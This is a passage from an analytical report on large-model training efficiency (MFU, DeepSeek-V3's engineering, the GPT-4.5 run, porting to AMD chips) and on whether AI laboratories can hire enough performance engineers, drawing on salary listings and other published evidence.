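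| Model or system | Year | Chips | MFU | Useful teraFLOP/s per chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | V100 | 21% | 27 |
| PaLM | 2022 | 6,144 TPU v4 | 46% | 127 |
| MegaScale, 175-billion-parameter model | 2024 | 12,288 A100-generation GPUs | 55% | 172 |
| Llama 3, 405 billion parameters | 2024 | up to 16,384 H100 | 38–43% | 380–430 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | 2,048 H800 | about 39% (calculated) | 386 |
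| Beam | 2026 | B300 | 21% | 473 |

He says in his talk that large training runs typically reach around 50% of the hardware's peak performance. That is high for software, since ordinary code usually reaches well under 1% of a processor's peak.

MFU has not risen steadily, partly because the chips have changed. Beam's MFU is about the same as GPT-3's, but each of its chips does more than 17 times as much useful arithmetic. Each also does slightly more than Llama 3's chips did, although Llama 3's MFU was twice as high. Peak arithmetic speed has grown faster than the speed of memory and of links between chips, so the same MFU is harder to reach on a newer chip, and a low MFU in 2026 is poor evidence of bad engineering.

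As with the imaginary Rubin run, the percentage depends on which peak it is measured against. DeepSeek-V3 did most of its multiplications with 8-bit numbers, and its 39% of the 16-bit peak is about 20% of the 8-bit peak.

Laboratories also count the required arithmetic differently. DeepSeek-V3 needs about 250 billion FLOP per token according to Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, whose authors work at DeepSeek. Multiplying its 37 billion active parameters by six gives only 222 billion, because that rule leaves out the comparisons between tokens in attention. With the lower count, the MFU would be 35% instead of 39%. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives a fuller formula:

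FLOP per token ≈ 6 × parameters + 12 × layers × width × context length

Width is the number of values the model uses to represent a token. The largest Llama 3 model has 126 layers and a width of 16,384. With texts of 8,192 tokens, the second term adds about 8% to the first, and with texts of 131,072 tokens it adds 134%. At the longer length, a laboratory that left out the second term would report less than half the MFU of a laboratory that included it, for the same run. Beam's developers left it out, but they estimate that it made up only about 2% of the arithmetic in their pretraining.

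The result also depends on which steps are averaged. Beam's steady-state figure is 21%, but the average over all steps was 18% because training ran slowly for a while after each restart. These slow periods alone reduced average throughput by about a seventh.

Finally, MFU gives no credit for reaching the same result with less arithmetic. (Contests such as Stanford's DAWNBench did, because they timed training to a fixed accuracy.)

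A comparison on the same chips with a similar model is better evidence of the value of engineering than these figures from different laboratories. ByteDance reported that its MegaScale training software ran 1.34 times as efficiently as Megatron-LM, NVIDIA's open training software, on 12,288 GPUs. This would let a laboratory do the same training with a quarter fewer chip-hours. Some of the gain came from small changes to the model. Specialists had already tuned Megatron-LM, so a laboratory starting with less efficient software could gain more.

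### DeepSeek-V3: getting around slow links

DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800 chips, which NVIDIA adapted from the H100 to comply with US export rules. Each machine held eight chips linked by NVLink, and a slower network called InfiniBand linked the machines. According to Zhao and colleagues, NVIDIA cut the NVLink bandwidth from 900 to 400 gigabytes a second but left the rest of the chip similar to the H100. DeepSeek's engineers therefore had nearly the H100's arithmetic speed but less than half its bandwidth between chips in the same machine.

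The engineers avoided tensor parallelism in training because it would have sent too much data over the weakened links. They therefore had to fit the model into memory in other ways. For example, during the backward pass the chips recomputed some intermediate results that took little compute, instead of storing them. The engineers also divided the model into 16 pipeline stages and spread the sub-networks of each layer over 64 GPUs in eight machines.

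This arrangement created a lot of traffic between machines. The technical report puts the ratio of computation to communication at roughly one to one. If the chips had alternated between computing and communicating, they would have spent about half their time waiting.

The engineers designed a schedule called DualPipe to overlap computation with communication. It pairs the forward pass of one portion of the batch with the backward pass of another, and divides both passes into smaller pieces. While the chip computes attention for one portion, it can send or receive the other portion's tokens. According to the technical report, this completely hides the traffic between sub-networks and between pipeline stages. Full overlap could at most double the speed compared with no overlap. The gain over a competent rival would be smaller, since other training software also overlaps some communication.

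DualPipe also shortens the idle gaps, but hardly more than the earlier ZB1P schedule does. Its idle time is (P/2 − 1)(F&B + B − 3W), where F&B is the time for an overlapped forward and backward pass. If there are 16 stages, F takes one unit of time, B two and W one, and overlapping saves no time, then F&B takes three units. The idle time is then 14 units, compared with 15 for ZB1P and 45 for 1F1B.

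DualPipe's drawback is that each chip has to keep two copies of its share of the parameters. According to later work cited in *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025), the part of the design that needs the second copy is unnecessary, so even a good team working under pressure may not find the simplest version first.

### Routing, balance and PTX

The overlap works only if the transfers take no longer than the arithmetic. DeepSeek-V3 sends each token to eight of 256 sub-networks, plus one that all tokens use. If the eight were on eight different machines, the token would have to cross InfiniBand eight times, so the engineers limited each token to four machines. The token crosses InfiniBand once for each machine, then travels over NVLink, which is about three times as fast, to the GPUs that need it. The four-machine limit is part of the model's design, so whoever chose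 it had to understand both the network and how the model learns.

DeepSeek's engineers also had to keep the load even across sub-networks. The model scores each sub-network for each token and sends the token to those with the highest scores. Developers usually penalise uneven loads during training, but too strong a penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek's engineers instead added an adjustable number to each sub-network's scores. After each training step, they lowered it for overloaded sub-networks and raised it for underused ones. The number affects only where tokens go, not how much weight the sub-networks' results receive. DeepSeek reported that the load stayed balanced throughout training and that the model never dropped a token.

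The chips' own processing units had to manage these transfers. DeepSeek's engineers reserved 20 of each H800's 132 multiprocessors for communication, which left about 15% fewer for arithmetic. They wrote the communication kernels partly in PTX, NVIDIA's low-level instruction language, and tuned the transfer sizes automatically. Together, these reduced the kernels' use of the L2 cache, a shared on-chip memory, so the kernels interfered less with the multiprocessors doing arithmetic. PTX runs only on NVIDIA's chips, so the Huawei chips that DeepSeek has also used would need different code.

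### Training with 8-bit numbers

DeepSeek-V3 did most of its matrix multiplications with 8-bit numbers. In theory, this doubles their speed compared with 16 bits, but it makes it harder to keep the model accurate. An 8-bit format covers only a narrow range of values, so programs first scale the numbers to fit. If a whole matrix shares one scaling factor, a single very large number pushes the others to the bottom of the range, where the format can barely distinguish them. DeepSeek's engineers therefore gave a separate factor to each group of 128 values and each 128-by-128 block of parameters.

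They also found that the H800 keeps only about 14 bits of the running total when it adds up the products in an 8-bit multiplication. In a preliminary test with sums of 4,096 products, this caused errors of up to nearly 2%. Their kernel therefore moves the partial sum to the ordinary cores after every 128 products and continues the addition there with 32 bits. The move would normally slow down the Tensor Cores, so two groups of threads take turns, one multiplying while the other moves its sums.

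Some parts of the model, including attention and the choice of sub-networks, stayed in higher precision. To check the method, DeepSeek trained two smaller models on about a trillion tokens each. Their loss (prediction error) stayed within 0.25% of the loss from 16-bit training, which is within the normal randomness of training, according to the technical report.

Zhao and colleagues describe a number format based on logarithms that was more accurate than the usual 8-bit formats at the same size. They did not use it because converting numbers into and out of it during transfers would have added 50–100% to the overhead.

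### What DeepSeek measured, and what others inferred

DeepSeek reports that the whole training took 2.788 million H800 GPU-hours, with each trillion tokens of pretraining taking 3.7 days on its cluster, and that it never had to return to an earlier checkpoint because of a problem with the loss. These figures reflect all the techniques combined, so we cannot use them to work out how much the overlap, the routing limit or the 8-bit arithmetic each contributed. The doubling from 8-bit numbers is a theoretical figure for the multiplications alone.

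The $5.576 million cost is the number of GPU-hours multiplied by an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour. The technical report states that this figure excludes earlier research and experiments, so the full cost of developing the model was higher. Efficient code would have made those experiments cheaper too. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for DeepSeek, China, OpenAI, NVIDIA, xAI, TSMC, Stargate, and AI Megaclusters*, Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI says that training code largely determines both how long training takes and how fast a laboratory can experiment.

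According to its technical report, DeepSeek used customised PTX instructions in its communication kernels. Some commentators concluded more broadly that DeepSeek had bypassed CUDA, NVIDIA's programming platform, but PTX is part of that platform, and NVIDIA's compiler translates ordinary CUDA code into it.

Comparing DeepSeek-V3 with Llama 3 better shows what the engineering achieved. By Zhao and colleagues' count, the largest Llama 3 model needs 2,448 billion FLOP per token, nearly ten times as many as DeepSeek-V3. Useful arithmetic per chip was about the same in both runs, so most of the saving per token came from the model's design, which activates only a small share of its parameters. But that design needs far more communication between machines, and DeepSeek had slower links than Meta. Without the overlap and the 8-bit arithmetic, DeepSeek would probably have lost a good part of the saving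 because its chips would have sat idle.

### The GPT-4.5 run

The OpenAI *GPT-4.5 System Card* (2025) describes GPT-4.5 as the company's largest model yet. Later that year, OpenAI published a recorded discussion in which Sam Altman asked team members how they had trained the model. Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, which is a set of machine-generated notes, and *GPT-4.5*, an annotated page on Glenn K. Lockwood's website, both quote the discussion at length.

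OpenAI's team started preparing for the GPT-4.5 training run about a year ahead and did several large trial runs. The model and systems engineers worked on the design together, starting six to nine months before launch. Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, said the team couldn't have trained GPT-4.5 on the same software as GPT-4. No single cluster had enough computing power, so they had to train across several.

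They began the run with many problems unsolved. Failures were frequent at first because the hardware was new and the team had not yet learned how it failed, but they became much rarer later. Tootoonchian recalled that the estimated time to completion on the team's status tracker fell from something like two years to "something tangible" as they fixed the problems. Lockwood takes this to mean that at first training was far slower than predicted. The two years may have been a loose figure, but engineers seem to have recovered a lot of computing power during the run.

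One fault shows why scale makes debugging hard. The run crashed only about once every hundred or thousand steps, and the team had several open bugs with apparently different symptoms. They voted on the most likely cause, and the correct one, a simple and widely used summation function in PyTorch, got the fewest votes. An engineer found the fault by reading through the code and noticing a path that OpenAI's run reached but most users never do. Fixing it resolved all the open bugs.

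OpenAI mostly used its own kernels, written in Triton, and fell back on PyTorch's standard operations where speed hardly mattered. The fault was in one of those PyTorch operations. A small test could easily have missed it. If a fault is equally likely on every chip and stops a 10,000-chip run once every 1,000 steps, a single chip would show it about once in ten million steps. The team could also easily have ignored it, since the run could restart after each crash, but Tootoonchian described finding such faults as a matter of discipline. The team had built systems to distinguish between hardware faults, corrupted data and programming errors.

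Tootoonchian put fault tolerance first among the needs for another tenfold increase in scale. He wanted the network to work around its own faults so that the training software wouldn't have to. He also said that the GPT-4.5 run had been at the limit of what the team could keep up with using its earlier system.

Computing power may no longer be the main limit. In the same discussion, team members said that OpenAI was no longer compute-constrained on the best models it could produce, and that data had become the limit for some purposes. If data is the limit, a higher MFU still makes a run cheaper, but the laboratory can't turn all of the saving into a better model. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) later estimated that GPT-5 had very likely used less training computation than GPT-4.5, because OpenAI had concentrated on post-training (further training after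 the model has learned from general text) with a smaller model, but Epoch AI did not expect GPT-6 to repeat the drop.

GPT-4.5 took hundreds of people and almost all of OpenAI's effort, according to the team. When Altman asked how few people could now retrain a GPT-4-level model from scratch, the answer was perhaps five to ten. They would have had OpenAI's existing software and the lessons of the larger run, so a new company could not expect to do the same with ten good engineers. A laboratory seems to need specialists most when it first trains at a new scale, and much less once it has the tools.

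## How many people can do this work, and can the leading laboratories hire them?

OpenAI's team guessed that five to ten people could now retrain a model like GPT-4, and 13 people wrote the four FlashAttention papers. A few good engineers can evidently do a lot. It is harder to say whether the leading laboratories can find enough of them, partly because people discussing it tend to confuse three claims: that the skill is rare, that it is in short supply, and that it is a bottleneck.

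### Rarity, shortage and bottleneck

A skill is rare if few people have it. There is a shortage if employers can't fill jobs at the going wage. The skill is a bottleneck if more people with it would speed up the development of better models.

A small pool of qualified engineers, unfilled posts and slower AI progress can each occur without the others. Very few people can repair church organs, but there are enough of them as long as few organs break. A laboratory might have unfilled posts for kernel engineers and lose little if its next model has to wait for data anyway. Another might fill every post and still be held back because it never created more posts that would have been worth their cost.

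| Claim | Evidence that would support it | Weaker evidence that people mistake for it |
|---|---|---|
| Rarity | A count of the people who can do the work to a stated standard | High pay, which may come from high demand |
| Shortage | Posts that stay empty although the employer pays as much as its rivals | An advert that stays online |
| Bottleneck | Work that waits for an engineer and moves once one arrives | An empty post |

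A shortage rarely affects all employers equally. Employers that can't fill their posts offer higher pay, and those that can't afford to match it stop competing for engineers. The richest employers then fill their teams while the rest go without, so OpenAI and Anthropic could be fully staffed even if there were a severe shortage elsewhere.

### What the available counts measure

There seems to be no census of performance engineers. The largest relevant figure comes from *Business*, the opening part of NVIDIA's annual report for fiscal 2026, which counts over 7.5 million developers who use CUDA and the company's other software tools. That count is imprecise, since NVIDIA's *2026 Highlights* (2026) reprints a line from Forbes that gives CUDA "over 4 million developers". Neither number shows how many people can do low-level optimisation, because NVIDIA's tools also serve games, robots and cars,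 and a developer can use CUDA through PyTorch without writing a kernel.

Counting the 13 FlashAttention authors gives too low a figure, because it leaves out most of the NVIDIA specialists behind cuDNN and anyone who writes kernels that a laboratory keeps to itself. Contributor lists for open projects such as Triton or CUTLASS (NVIDIA's open collection of building blocks for matrix kernels) can include people who only corrected a line of documentation, and they omit people whose employers don't publish code. Author lists on model reports often mix people who tuned the training run with those who prepared the data or tested the model.

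Counting contest entrants gives a number in between. GPU MODE, an online community of GPU programmers, holds competitions in which the fastest kernel that passes the checks wins. One in the summer of 2026 had 183 participants, according to *Trustworthy Numerical Software in the Age of AI* (2026). The entrant who came twelfth was new to QR factorisation, the matrix operation in the contest, and had used an AI coding agent to make more than 1,500 submissions in two weeks. A high place is therefore no longer good evidence of a person's own skill, and many experts at laboratories presumably never enter. GPU MODE's membership would be an even looser measure, since joining its chat server requires no skill.

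There is one published guess at the number of people who build and run clusters, as opposed to writing kernels. In *AI ambition means little without the people to run it*, Hawkins puts the number in the UK and Europe at "hundreds to a few thousand", but gives no source. He runs CUDO Compute, which rents out GPUs, and wants public bodies to co-fund training in skills that companies like his need.

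Shortage claims from recruiters and training companies deserve little weight. Recruiters earn fees from employers who expect to struggle to hire on their own, and training companies sell courses to people who expect the skill to pay. Neither loses much if the claim is exaggerated.

### A rough estimate

The estimate below is original to this report, and readers can substitute their own assumptions. It separates two levels of skill. A working specialist can diagnose why a kernel or a large run is slow on current accelerators and make it substantially faster. A leading specialist could write one of the first near-peak kernels for a new chip, or plan a training run at a scale that nobody has tried.

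The first assumption is that about twelve laboratories train very large models, including the six named at the start. Useful public evidence on team size exists only for Anthropic, which used a hiring test to help recruit dozens of engineers, including most of its performance team. With allowances for growth and for bigger companies, the estimate is 50 to 150 working specialists at each laboratory.

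The number of these engineers at chip makers and cloud companies is harder to estimate. NVIDIA reports that more than half of its engineers work on software, but that includes software for graphics, cars and much else. The range of 1,000 to 5,000 for this group is a guess, and it affects the total more than any other assumption.

| Employers | Working specialists | Of whom leading specialists |
|---|---|---|
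| Twelve AI laboratories | 600–1,800 | 60–240 |
| Chip makers and cloud companies | 1,000–5,000 | 50–300 |
| Start-ups, trading firms, universities, national laboratories | 500–3,000 | 20–100 |
| Total | 2,100–9,800 | 130–640 |

Starting from NVIDIA's 7.5 million developers gives a similar answer, but only because the fractions can be adjusted to fit. If 1% of them have written a serious kernel, and 5% of those can get close to a data-centre chip's peak, the total is 3,750. Fractions of 0.3% and 2% give 450, while 3% and 10% give 22,500. The true number could well lie outside the table's range, but it is very unlikely to be in the hundreds of thousands.

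Few people have this skill, but that alone doesn't make it hard for one rich company to hire them. A laboratory that wants 100 more specialists needs between 1% and 5% of the pool, which is a lot of recruiting but feasible. If all twelve laboratories want 100 more in the same year, they need 1,200 people, between an eighth and more than half of everyone who can do the work. One laboratory can end its own shortage by outbidding the others, but all twelve can end theirs only by hiring from companies outside the group or training new people.

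### How Anthropic found its engineers

The best account of such a search is in *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations*, by Tristan Hume, a lead on Anthropic's performance optimisation team. In November 2023, Anthropic was preparing to train Claude 3 Opus. It had secured new TPU and GPU clusters, and a large Trainium cluster was on its way, but Hume writes that the company did not have enough performance engineers for its new scale.

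Hume posted on Twitter and asked people to email. More promising candidates replied than Anthropic could interview, so he spent two weeks building a test in which applicants had four hours to speed up a program on a simulated accelerator. One applicant scored far above everyone else and started work in early February, about three months after the search began and two weeks after the first hires from ordinary interviews started.

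His first weeks are the closest thing to direct public evidence of a bottleneck. According to Hume, he immediately began optimising kernels and found a workaround for a compiler bug that was blocking a launch. This is a single anecdote from an employer, and another engineer might have found the same workaround a week later, but in this case a launch was held up until someone with the skill arrived.

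Over 1,000 people have since taken the test, and dozens of them now work at Anthropic. If "dozens" means 30 to 90, at most 9% of those who took the test now work there. The low share could mean that few applicants were good enough, that Anthropic had a limited number of posts and could be selective, or that some of the best applicants went elsewhere.

Hume writes that Anthropic still needs more strong engineers. But his post is partly a recruitment advert, with an address for job applications at the end, and few companies would say in such a post that they had enough staff. His admission that the team was too small in 2023 is better evidence because it is less flattering to the company.

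### What the laboratories pay

Anthropic and OpenAI publish salary ranges, so performance engineers' pay can be compared with their colleagues'. The performance jobs in the table are Anthropic's *Performance Engineer, GPU* (2025), and OpenAI's *Software Engineer, Kernel Performance & AI Tooling* and *Software Engineer, Inference* (2025), which is a kernels job. The research jobs are Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Pretraining*, and OpenAI's *Research Engineer / Research Scientist* (2025) and *Research Engineer/Research Scientist, RL/Reasoning*. The ordinary software jobs are Anthropic's *Staff Software Engineer, Platform* and *Software Engineer, Full-stack*, and OpenAI's *Software Engineer, Core Science* (2026).

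| Company | Job | Salary range | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | GPU performance | $280,000–850,000 | September 2025, open in August 2026 |
| Anthropic | Pretraining research | $350,000–850,000 | undated |
| Anthropic | Platform software, senior | $320,000–405,000 | undated |
| Anthropic | Full-stack software | $300,000–320,000 | undated |
| OpenAI | Inference kernels | $295,000–530,000 | August 2025 |
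| OpenAI | ChatGPT agent research | $295,000–530,000 | September 2025 |
| OpenAI | Kernel performance and AI tools | $266,000–445,000 | undated |
| OpenAI | Reasoning research | $295,000–445,000 | May 2026 |
| OpenAI | Core science software | $293,000–385,000 | May 2026 |

At both companies, the highest salary for performance work equals the highest for research. At Anthropic it is about twice the highest for senior platform engineers. The difference is smaller at OpenAI, where the top salary is $445,000 for kernel work and $385,000 for the software job. These companies evidently find performance engineers about as hard to get as researchers, or about as valuable, but the salaries are not evidence that they are harder to get.

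Pay seems to have risen for technical staff in general. An apparently older Anthropic advert for a *Research Engineer, Pre-training* offers $340,000 to $425,000, and the company now offers up to twice as much for similar work. If performance engineers had become scarcer than researchers, their pay should have risen more than researchers' pay, and it hasn't.

Anthropic's highest advertised salary for GPU performance work is three times its lowest, while for full-stack engineers the highest is only 7% above the lowest. The performance range is wider partly because the advert covers several levels of seniority. The wide range is also consistent with the best performance engineers being worth far more than the average, because a company can run one excellent kernel on every chip it owns. The lowest salary for performance work, $280,000, is below the lowest for either ordinary software job, so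 Anthropic seems willing to hire beginners.

These figures leave out equity, which may be worth more than the salary and which the companies don't publish. Small differences between adverts also mean little, because pay ranges vary even between similar jobs. An older listing, OpenAI's *GPU Kernels Engineer*, offered $240,000 to $440,000, while a related job in compilers and kernels offered $310,000 to $550,000.

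In November 2024, *Amazon, Apple and NVIDIA compete for GPU talent* (Buntz, 2024) analysed more than 500 job postings and found that performance engineers already had the highest median pay of all the GPU-related jobs. Senior performance engineers could expect $180,000 to $340,000. The postings came largely from chip makers and big technology companies, so the gap between those figures and Anthropic's probably reflects differences between employers more than a rise in pay over two years.

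### Vacancies and departures

Anthropic first published its GPU advert on 22 September 2025, and it was still open eleven months later. That doesn't prove a shortage, because Anthropic sets no deadline and reviews applications as they come in, so the same advert could have produced ten hires or none. Long-lived adverts are normal at Anthropic, including for jobs outside kernel work. Its *Research Engineer, RL Engineering* (2025), a job improving the systems for a later stage of training, stayed open for ten months. That job pays at least $500,000 and requires four years of software engineering, with experience of large systems only a bonus.

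Adverts that disappear are no more informative, because the company may have filled the job or dropped it. In August 2025 OpenAI took down its advert for *Software Engineer, Inference*, a job writing CUDA kernels at $310,000 to $460,000. It has also closed its advert for *Software Engineer, GPU Kernels*.

Demand has clearly not gone away, though. Anthropic has advertised for people to write kernels for Google's chips (*TPU Kernel Engineer*) and to speed up the software that serves its models (*Performance Engineer, Inference Engine*). OpenAI has advertised for people to join its kernels team and get new kinds of chip ready for large-scale training (*Software Engineer, Accelerators*). But OpenAI listed 818 open jobs, from sales directors in Tokyo to actuator engineers, and a job board that carried Anthropic's *Staff+ Software Engineer, Full-stack* (2026) counted 414 at Anthropic in July 2026.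 Companies growing this fast have vacancies for almost everything. To tell whether the adverts reflect a shortage, we would need to know how many people each company wanted, how many it hired and how long each hire took.

NVIDIA employs many of these specialists, so any poaching should be visible there. Its staff turnover in fiscal 2026 was only 3.7%, according to Game Industry Library's (2026) summary of the company's annual report. This gives no sign of a general exodus, but the figure covers the whole company. The departure of a hundred kernel writers would hardly change it, even though a hundred could be a large part of the world's leading specialists.

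### Who goes without

The value of an engineer depends on how many chips the employer has. At the rental price of $2 an hour used earlier, 100,000 GPUs cost about $1.75 billion a year. Anthropic's highest salary for performance work, $850,000, is 0.05% of that. If an engineer raises the cluster's throughput by 0.1%, the gain is worth about twice that salary. Even if equity brings the cost of an engineer to $5 million a year, a gain of 0.3% covers it.

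A start-up with 100 GPUs spends $1.75 million a year on them. The same engineer would cost nearly half as much as the chips and would have to make them almost 50% faster for the company to break even. A small company is usually better off renting more GPUs or using free kernels. The same is true of university groups, which have less money.

Money should therefore rarely stop a leading laboratory from hiring a good performance engineer. If it still doesn't have enough of them, it probably can't find people who meet its standard, can't absorb new hires quickly, or wants one of the few hundred leading specialists, who already have well-paid jobs.

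Chip makers trying to catch up with NVIDIA are in a different position, because they need good kernels before customers will buy many of their chips. They therefore have to pay for the skill before the revenue arrives. In 2026, AMD and GPU MODE ran a contest to speed up whole models on AMD's hardware. AMD offered a grand prize of $650,000, and its *New GPU MODE Virtual Hackathon* also lists a first prize of $350,000, for individuals or teams of up to three. According to *KernelBot*, GPU MODE's contest platform publishes all entries under a permissive licence after each competition, so a sponsor can get usable code from people it doesn't employ. The contest was surely also marketing, but if AMD could easily hire all the kernel writers it wanted, it would have less reason to offer a small team more than most kernel writers earn in a year.

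The laboratories may also find skill with less common chips scarce. OpenAI offers $325,000 to $490,000 for a *Software Engineer, Inference* to run its models on AMD's GPUs. The top of that range is 10% higher than the top for its general kernel performance job, but two adverts can't establish a premium for AMD skills, since the AMD job may be more senior.

Universities seem to have lost engineers to finance before the AI boom. Hawkins writes that London's financial firms began recruiting from university supercomputing centres once they saw that the engineers' skills could speed up trading, which raised salaries and left fewer engineers in research. He gives no numbers, but the claim is plausible because speed is worth more money to a trading firm than to a university.

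The leading laboratories can probably hire most of the performance engineers they need, and the shortage mainly affects challenger chipmakers, start-ups and universities. The evidence for this comes largely from Anthropic, which admitted a shortage but later built a team of dozens. Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and DeepSeek may have had more trouble hiring. The laboratories' needs also grow with the size of their training runs, as OpenAI's GPT-4.5 team found. Delays caused by a lack of engineers would be evidence against this conclusion, especially at a company that already paid top salaries, but laboratories seldom publish the reasons for their delays.

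### How long it takes to learn

Several of Anthropic's best performers came straight from undergraduate study. Hume's test was especially useful for finding such people because their résumés showed little experience. He deliberately left deep learning out of the test, since most performance engineers had not worked on it yet and could learn the details on the job. More people could therefore do this work after some training than do it now. They include programmers who have made trading systems, scientific simulations or other demanding software run fast.

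Anthropic asks applicants for a bachelor's degree or equivalent experience, and for its *Performance Engineer* role it also asks for significant experience in software or machine learning, "particularly at supercomputing scale". In its older listing for GPU kernels, OpenAI asked for at least five years of experience. A reasonable guess, again without a published source, is that a strong programmer needs one to two years to become useful on kernels and three to five years to take charge of the performance of a large run.

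Kernel programming is quicker to learn because one person can practise on one chip. Renting a GPU for 500 hours at $2 an hour costs $1,000. GPU MODE's contests are free to enter because its sponsors pay for the computing, and according to its *Getting Started* page, participants don't need their own GPU. However, *KernelBot* mentions a lack of high-quality public kernels to learn from, which is one reason the platform publishes its entries.

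Newcomers also have less to catch up on than in most technical fields, because part of what experts know goes out of date with each chip generation. When a new chip arrives, veterans still know the mathematics and have a sense of which parts of a program take the most time, but they have to learn the chip's instructions along with everyone else.

Nobody practises large runs privately, however, because a day on 16,384 GPUs, the number Meta used for Llama 3, costs about $790,000 at the same price. Smaller clusters are a poor substitute, because many faults show up only when thousands of chips run together. An engineer also gets few attempts. OpenAI began preparing for GPT-4.5 about a year ahead, so someone who has seen two runs of that size from planning to completion has probably spent several years at a leading laboratory.

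Hawkins makes a similar complaint about GPU cluster operators, who he says have no established training route in large-scale networking. Universities can teach the principles of parallel programming and numerical analysis, but few can offer experience with ten thousand accelerators. Higher pay should bring in more kernel writers within a year or two, but the supply of people who can run the largest clusters can grow only as fast as the clusters' owners are willing to train them. A laboratory that wants an experienced person today usually has to hire one from a competitor.

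## What happens when a laboratory moves to a different chip?

Moving to a different chip is the nearest thing to an experiment on what performance engineers contribute. The laboratory knows the new chip's rated speed, but most of the tuning that engineers did for the old chip doesn't carry over. If its software runs much faster on the new chip a year later, the improvement is a rough measure of the engineers' work. This measure can be distorted if the new chip is worse, its manufacturer's tools are immature, or engineers have too few chips to test their software on.

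Laboratories have good reasons to switch anyway. Zhang, Rahman and colleagues (2026) report in *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* that Meta uses NVIDIA's GPUs, AMD's GPUs and its own MTIA chips, partly to cut costs and partly to avoid depending on one supplier. They also describe how Meta prepared AMD's MI350X for training. They all work at Meta or AMD, so they had an interest in a good result, but they report in detail what they had to change.

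### What engineers have to rewrite

AMD's tools translate CUDA code into HIP, the company's own programming interface, and most programs then work with little manual effort, but they may run slowly. For example, threads on NVIDIA's chips work in groups of 32, while those on AMD's MI350X work in groups of 64, so a kernel designed around groups of 32 can waste part of each group.

A coding practice that is harmless on one chip can slow a program down on another, as one of Meta's kernels shows. Meta's recommendation models, which predict what users will click on, look up entries in large tables, and this kernel first checks that each entry exists. In the original version, every thread that finds an invalid entry adds to one shared counter. The MI350X consists of eight compute dies, which have to exchange messages whenever their threads update the same number, so the threads queue. When 10% of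 the entries were invalid, the kernel took 9.0 milliseconds.

Zhang and colleagues made the threads in each block of 1,024 add up their counts before updating the shared counter. Ten rounds of pairwise addition in on-chip memory produce a single total, which one thread then adds to the counter. This cut the time to 2.1 milliseconds. When 20% of the entries were invalid, the new kernel made the MI350X 1.75 times as fast as NVIDIA's B200.

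Attention kernels needed different changes. Kernels for the H100 and B200 often load data four to seven steps ahead, but the MI350X lacks those chips' data-copying unit and works better with about two. Changes like this, including a faster formula for one mathematical function, cut one attention kernel's forward pass from 1.47 to 0.59 milliseconds.

Engineers also had to improve how AMD's library chooses among its matrix multiplication kernels. The library used to look up the best kernel in a table of earlier timings, but a recommendation model can contain thousands of different matrix sizes. A new program, Origami, instead predicts how long each tile size will take. Part of the prediction is the share of data that the chip will find in the cache that several compute units share. If these units work on a grid of R by C tiles, each h rows high and w columns wide, then

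hit rate = 1 − (R × h + C × w) / (R × C × (h + w))

Each die of the MI350X has 32 compute units. With square tiles in an 8-by-4 grid, the hit rate is 1 − 12/64, or 81%. The fraction's numerator is proportional to the data that the units need as a group, and its denominator to what they would load if they shared nothing. With the same tiles in a single row of 32, the hit rate is 1 − 33/64, or 48%, and the die has to fetch almost three times as much data from elsewhere. Origami therefore tries to keep neighbouring tiles on the same die. It makes each choice in microseconds, and the resulting kernels reach 93% of the speed of kernels that engineers tuned exhaustively.

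The library that moves data between chips needed similar work. AMD's version is derived from NVIDIA's, and one of its protocols wrote 128 bytes at a time. AMD's chips handle memory in lines of 64 bytes, so every write spanned two lines. A new protocol packs 56 bytes of data and an 8-byte marker into one line, which doubled the speed of two common operations. This and other changes raised the library's speed from half that of NVIDIA's to within 10–15% of it.

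Chips occasionally return a wrong number without crashing. To catch this, Meta's software repeats training steps and compares the results. If one GPU's result differs from those of all the others in its machine, the software takes the whole machine out of service. On new machines, the same test caught more than twice as many of these faults as AMD's own tool. To see where a run was losing time, Meta's engineers also had to add measurements that NVIDIA's monitoring tools already provided. The prediction error of models trained on AMD and NVIDIA chips differed by less than 0.3%.

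### AMD's chips in 2024

AMD's position was much worse two years earlier. Its MI300X, launched in late 2023, had a higher rated speed than NVIDIA's H100, more memory and a lower price. Patel, Nishball and Knuhtsen, of the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, spent five months comparing how fast these chips train models and published the results in *MI300X vs H100 vs H200 Benchmark Part 1* (2024).

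| | MI300X | H100 |
|---|---|---|
| Rated speed, 16-bit (teraFLOP/s) | 1,307 | 989 |
| Measured speed on matrix multiplication | about 620 | about 720 |
| Share of rated speed | 47% | 73% |
| Measured speed, 8-bit | about 990 | about 1,280 |
| Memory (gigabytes) | 192 | 80 |

AMD's engineers had already tuned the software behind the MI300X's results. One of them wrote an installation script of about 60 commands that took five hours to build everything from source, and dozens of others helped fix bugs. NVIDIA assigned one engineer to help, and the testers hardly needed him.

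Some of the faults were basic. PyTorch offers two ways to request a matrix multiplication, and for months the more common one was much slower on AMD's chips because it still called an older library. AMD fixed this after the testers reported it. Training with 8-bit numbers crashed at first, and when it worked, it was slower than training with 16-bit numbers.

At the end of the test, AMD supplied an experimental version of its software. Mistral 7B is a language model in which each token attends only to a window of recent tokens. With AMD's earlier software, the H100 had trained models of this kind more than 2.5 times as fast as the MI300X. With the new version, the H100 was only slightly faster on Mistral 7B, and the MI300X was faster on two Llama models. Software alone must have roughly doubled the MI300X's speed on Mistral 7B, since the chip had not changed. But AMD had not finished testing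 the new version, and Patel and colleagues expected the improvements to take another three to six months to reach ordinary users. NVIDIA's next generation of chips would be on sale by then.

Better software could not remove all of the MI300X's disadvantages. Both companies advertised about 450 gigabytes a second for the links between GPUs in the same machine. On NVIDIA's machines, any two GPUs could use all of it. An MI300X had seven separate links of 64 gigabytes a second, one to each of the other GPUs in the machine, so it reached the advertised figure only when it sent data to all seven at once. A layer split between two MI300X chips could use only a seventh of that bandwidth. Across two machines, the H100 trained 10–25% faster, although AMD's communication software accounts for some of that gap.

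The test probably exaggerates how much a leading laboratory would have lost. It used standard PyTorch code because most customers use it, whereas OpenAI, for example, writes most of its own kernels. A company with good performance engineers could have fixed some of these problems itself, but it would have had to take those engineers off work on its NVIDIA chips.

### Did AMD lack engineers, or underpay them?

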